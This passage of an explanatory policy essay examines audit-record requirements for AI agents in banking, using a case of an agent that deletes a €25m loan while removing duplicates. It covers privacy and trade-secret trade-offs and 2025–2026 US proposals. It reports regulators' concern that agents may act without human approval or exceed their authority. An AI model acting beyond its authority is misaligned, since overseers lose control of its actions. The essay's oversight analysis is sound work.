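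The organization that uses the agents would be responsible for all seven clauses, even where it depends on suppliers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests that developers build the logging and deployers configure and protect it. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them keeps their records consistent.

The drill adapts the Basel Committee's suggestion that banks practise unplanned reports in calm periods. Ten items are few, but they would expose an organization with large gaps. If it could produce the records for 80% of its actions, its chance of passing with a random sample would be:

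0.80¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or 11%

With records for 99% of its actions, the chance would be about 90%. Half of the items have to come from outside records because an organization that failed to log a deletion could still retrieve every entry in its own log. The numbers in the draft are starting points that regulators would have to adjust with experience.

### The draft applied to the deleted loan

Under clause 5, software compares system A with the independent ledger by the next day and detects the error, a difference of €25m that is far above the bank's 1% tolerance. Comparing the two action logs reveals nothing wrong, because both contain the deletion. The bank could still have relied on the €775m figure for a few hours, so it would be wise to run the ledger comparison before anyone uses a figure to approve a loan.

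Most of the explanation comes from clause 2, which lets the officer read the instruction to remove duplicates, the list of twelve loans and the delete call for loan 1187. The identifier from clause 3 links the reported figure to the deletion, and the owner from clause 6 has to get the loan restored and the reports corrected. If the harness had recorded nothing, the outside record from clause 4 would still show the deletion, but not what the agent had read beforehand.

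The officer would still not know for certain why the model treated two different loans as one, although the officer could rerun the model on the saved inputs. If a manager had approved the deletion, the record would not show whether the manager had understood it.

The draft could also miss smaller errors entirely, such as the deletion of a €6m loan, which would fall within the bank's tolerance.

### Privacy, trade secrets and small operators

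To explain a deletion, the bank has to save what the model read, which may include customers' details and colleagues' emails. European data protection law requires organizations to limit the personal data they keep. *Auditable Agents* acknowledges this conflict but does not resolve it.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing identifiers as keyed hashes, fingerprints that depend on a secret key. An ordinary hash would give a four-digit loan number little protection, because anyone could hash all 10,000 possible numbers and look for a match. The full text would go into an encrypted or access-controlled store. Fewer people would then see it, but the bank would still have to keep it, because nobody can recover an instruction from its hash.

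The bank could keep the short entries as long as the data they describe and delete the full text earlier if nobody is likely to need it. If each entry contains only a fingerprint of the text, deleting the text leaves the hash chain intact. However, an officer who checks the record after the deletion can learn what the agent did but has much less evidence of why.

Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle. The auditor needs the inputs, outputs and version of the matching company's service, but not its source code. The U.S. Senate's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a different purpose. It would require large online platforms to document their interfaces for competing agents, but not to disclose source code. Hidden instructions from a harness supplier are harder to deal with, because they may have influenced the deletion. The supplier could let an auditor inspect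 them in confidence.

The burden on small operators is a serious objection. Hu and colleagues consider the argument that provenance costs favour organizations with more resources. They reply that lack of trust, not the cost of provenance, holds back the use of agents, and cite research on public trust in self-driving cars. That may be true of the whole industry, but a small firm would still have to pay for the same software as a large one.

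Limiting the duties to consequential actions helps more. A two-person shop whose agent sends invoices could use its email provider's records and its bank statements as outside records. Its software supplier could provide the logging by default. The shop may have nobody outside the operating team to run the drill, so a regulator could let an accountant run it once a year with fewer items.

### Proposals and opposition in 2025 and 2026

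Senator Mark Warner released the AI AGENT Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would require agents that act for consumers on large online platforms to keep real-time records of their actions and show them to the user on request. It would not cover the example bank's internal agents. NIST would have to identify or develop technical standards, including for auditable records. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) quotes Warner's reason, that agents "must be accountable to the people they serve". The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) said on 21 July that Warner was introducing the bill.

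The draft bill is weaker than a bank-style requirement in some ways. It does not require anyone to compare the agent's records with the platform's, and it exempts records the user has told the agent to delete. That exemption protects consumers' privacy, but a similar one for a bank's staff would let them remove evidence. The bill is broader in that it covers people who run an agent only for themselves. They would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could allow them to attest to their own compliance.

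Goodman, a law professor, thinks the bill would require records that current technology can't reliably provide. But Goodman also argues that a premature requirement can advance the technology if public institutions have the capacity to support that work. This argument supports funding research and standards more than it supports penalizing firms that can't yet explain their agents' decisions.

In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) welcomes the FRONTIER Act, another US measure on AI, but argues that oversight begins too late without records made as events happen and independent verification. Clauses 2 and 4 of the draft above would provide the records, and the drill would provide some of the verification.

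FINRA, which oversees US securities brokers, applies its existing rules to generative AI. FINRA's *GenAI* explains that these rules are meant to be technologically neutral, so firms that use the technology still have duties such as supervision and recordkeeping. According to Mayer Brown's *FINRA 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA suggests that firms log prompts and outputs and track model versions and timestamps. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* reports concerns that agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority or be hard to audit.

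In October 2025 SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to exclude AI-generated meeting transcripts from the communications that firms must keep. SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers* also asks for legal protection for firms with reasonable procedures. SIFMA argues that the rules create costs "without corresponding investor protection benefits", as quoted in InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs*.

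SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) supports this with surveys that SIFMA calls small and informal. SIFMA's members would save money under the change, so the surveys are weak evidence about costs and even weaker evidence about benefits. The letter concerns communications and does not oppose logs of agents' actions. A proposal described by the law firm Gibson Dunn would go further by excluding AI tools' inputs and outputs from the definition of a covered communication. If firms then stopped keeping those inputs, they could lose the text needed to explain an agent's action.

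In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce objected to a group of AI bills in New York City. The bills do not specifically concern agent logs, but the Chamber's objections would also apply to rules on those logs. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) argues on the Chamber's behalf that lawmakers should focus on clearly defined high-risk uses and settle the standards before enforcement begins, and warns of the burden on small businesses. The draft requirement meets the request for a focus on high-risk uses by covering only consequential actions. The request to settle standards before enforcement is a good reason to run the drills without penalties for the first year.

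A separate paper from IBM argues that financial institutions can extend their existing controls on models to agents, with continuous monitoring and clear responsibilities, and do not need a new governance system. This could work for the example bank if those controls included an independent record of deletions and a comparison with the ledger. The bank could then adopt all seven clauses under its existing rules, without waiting for a new law.
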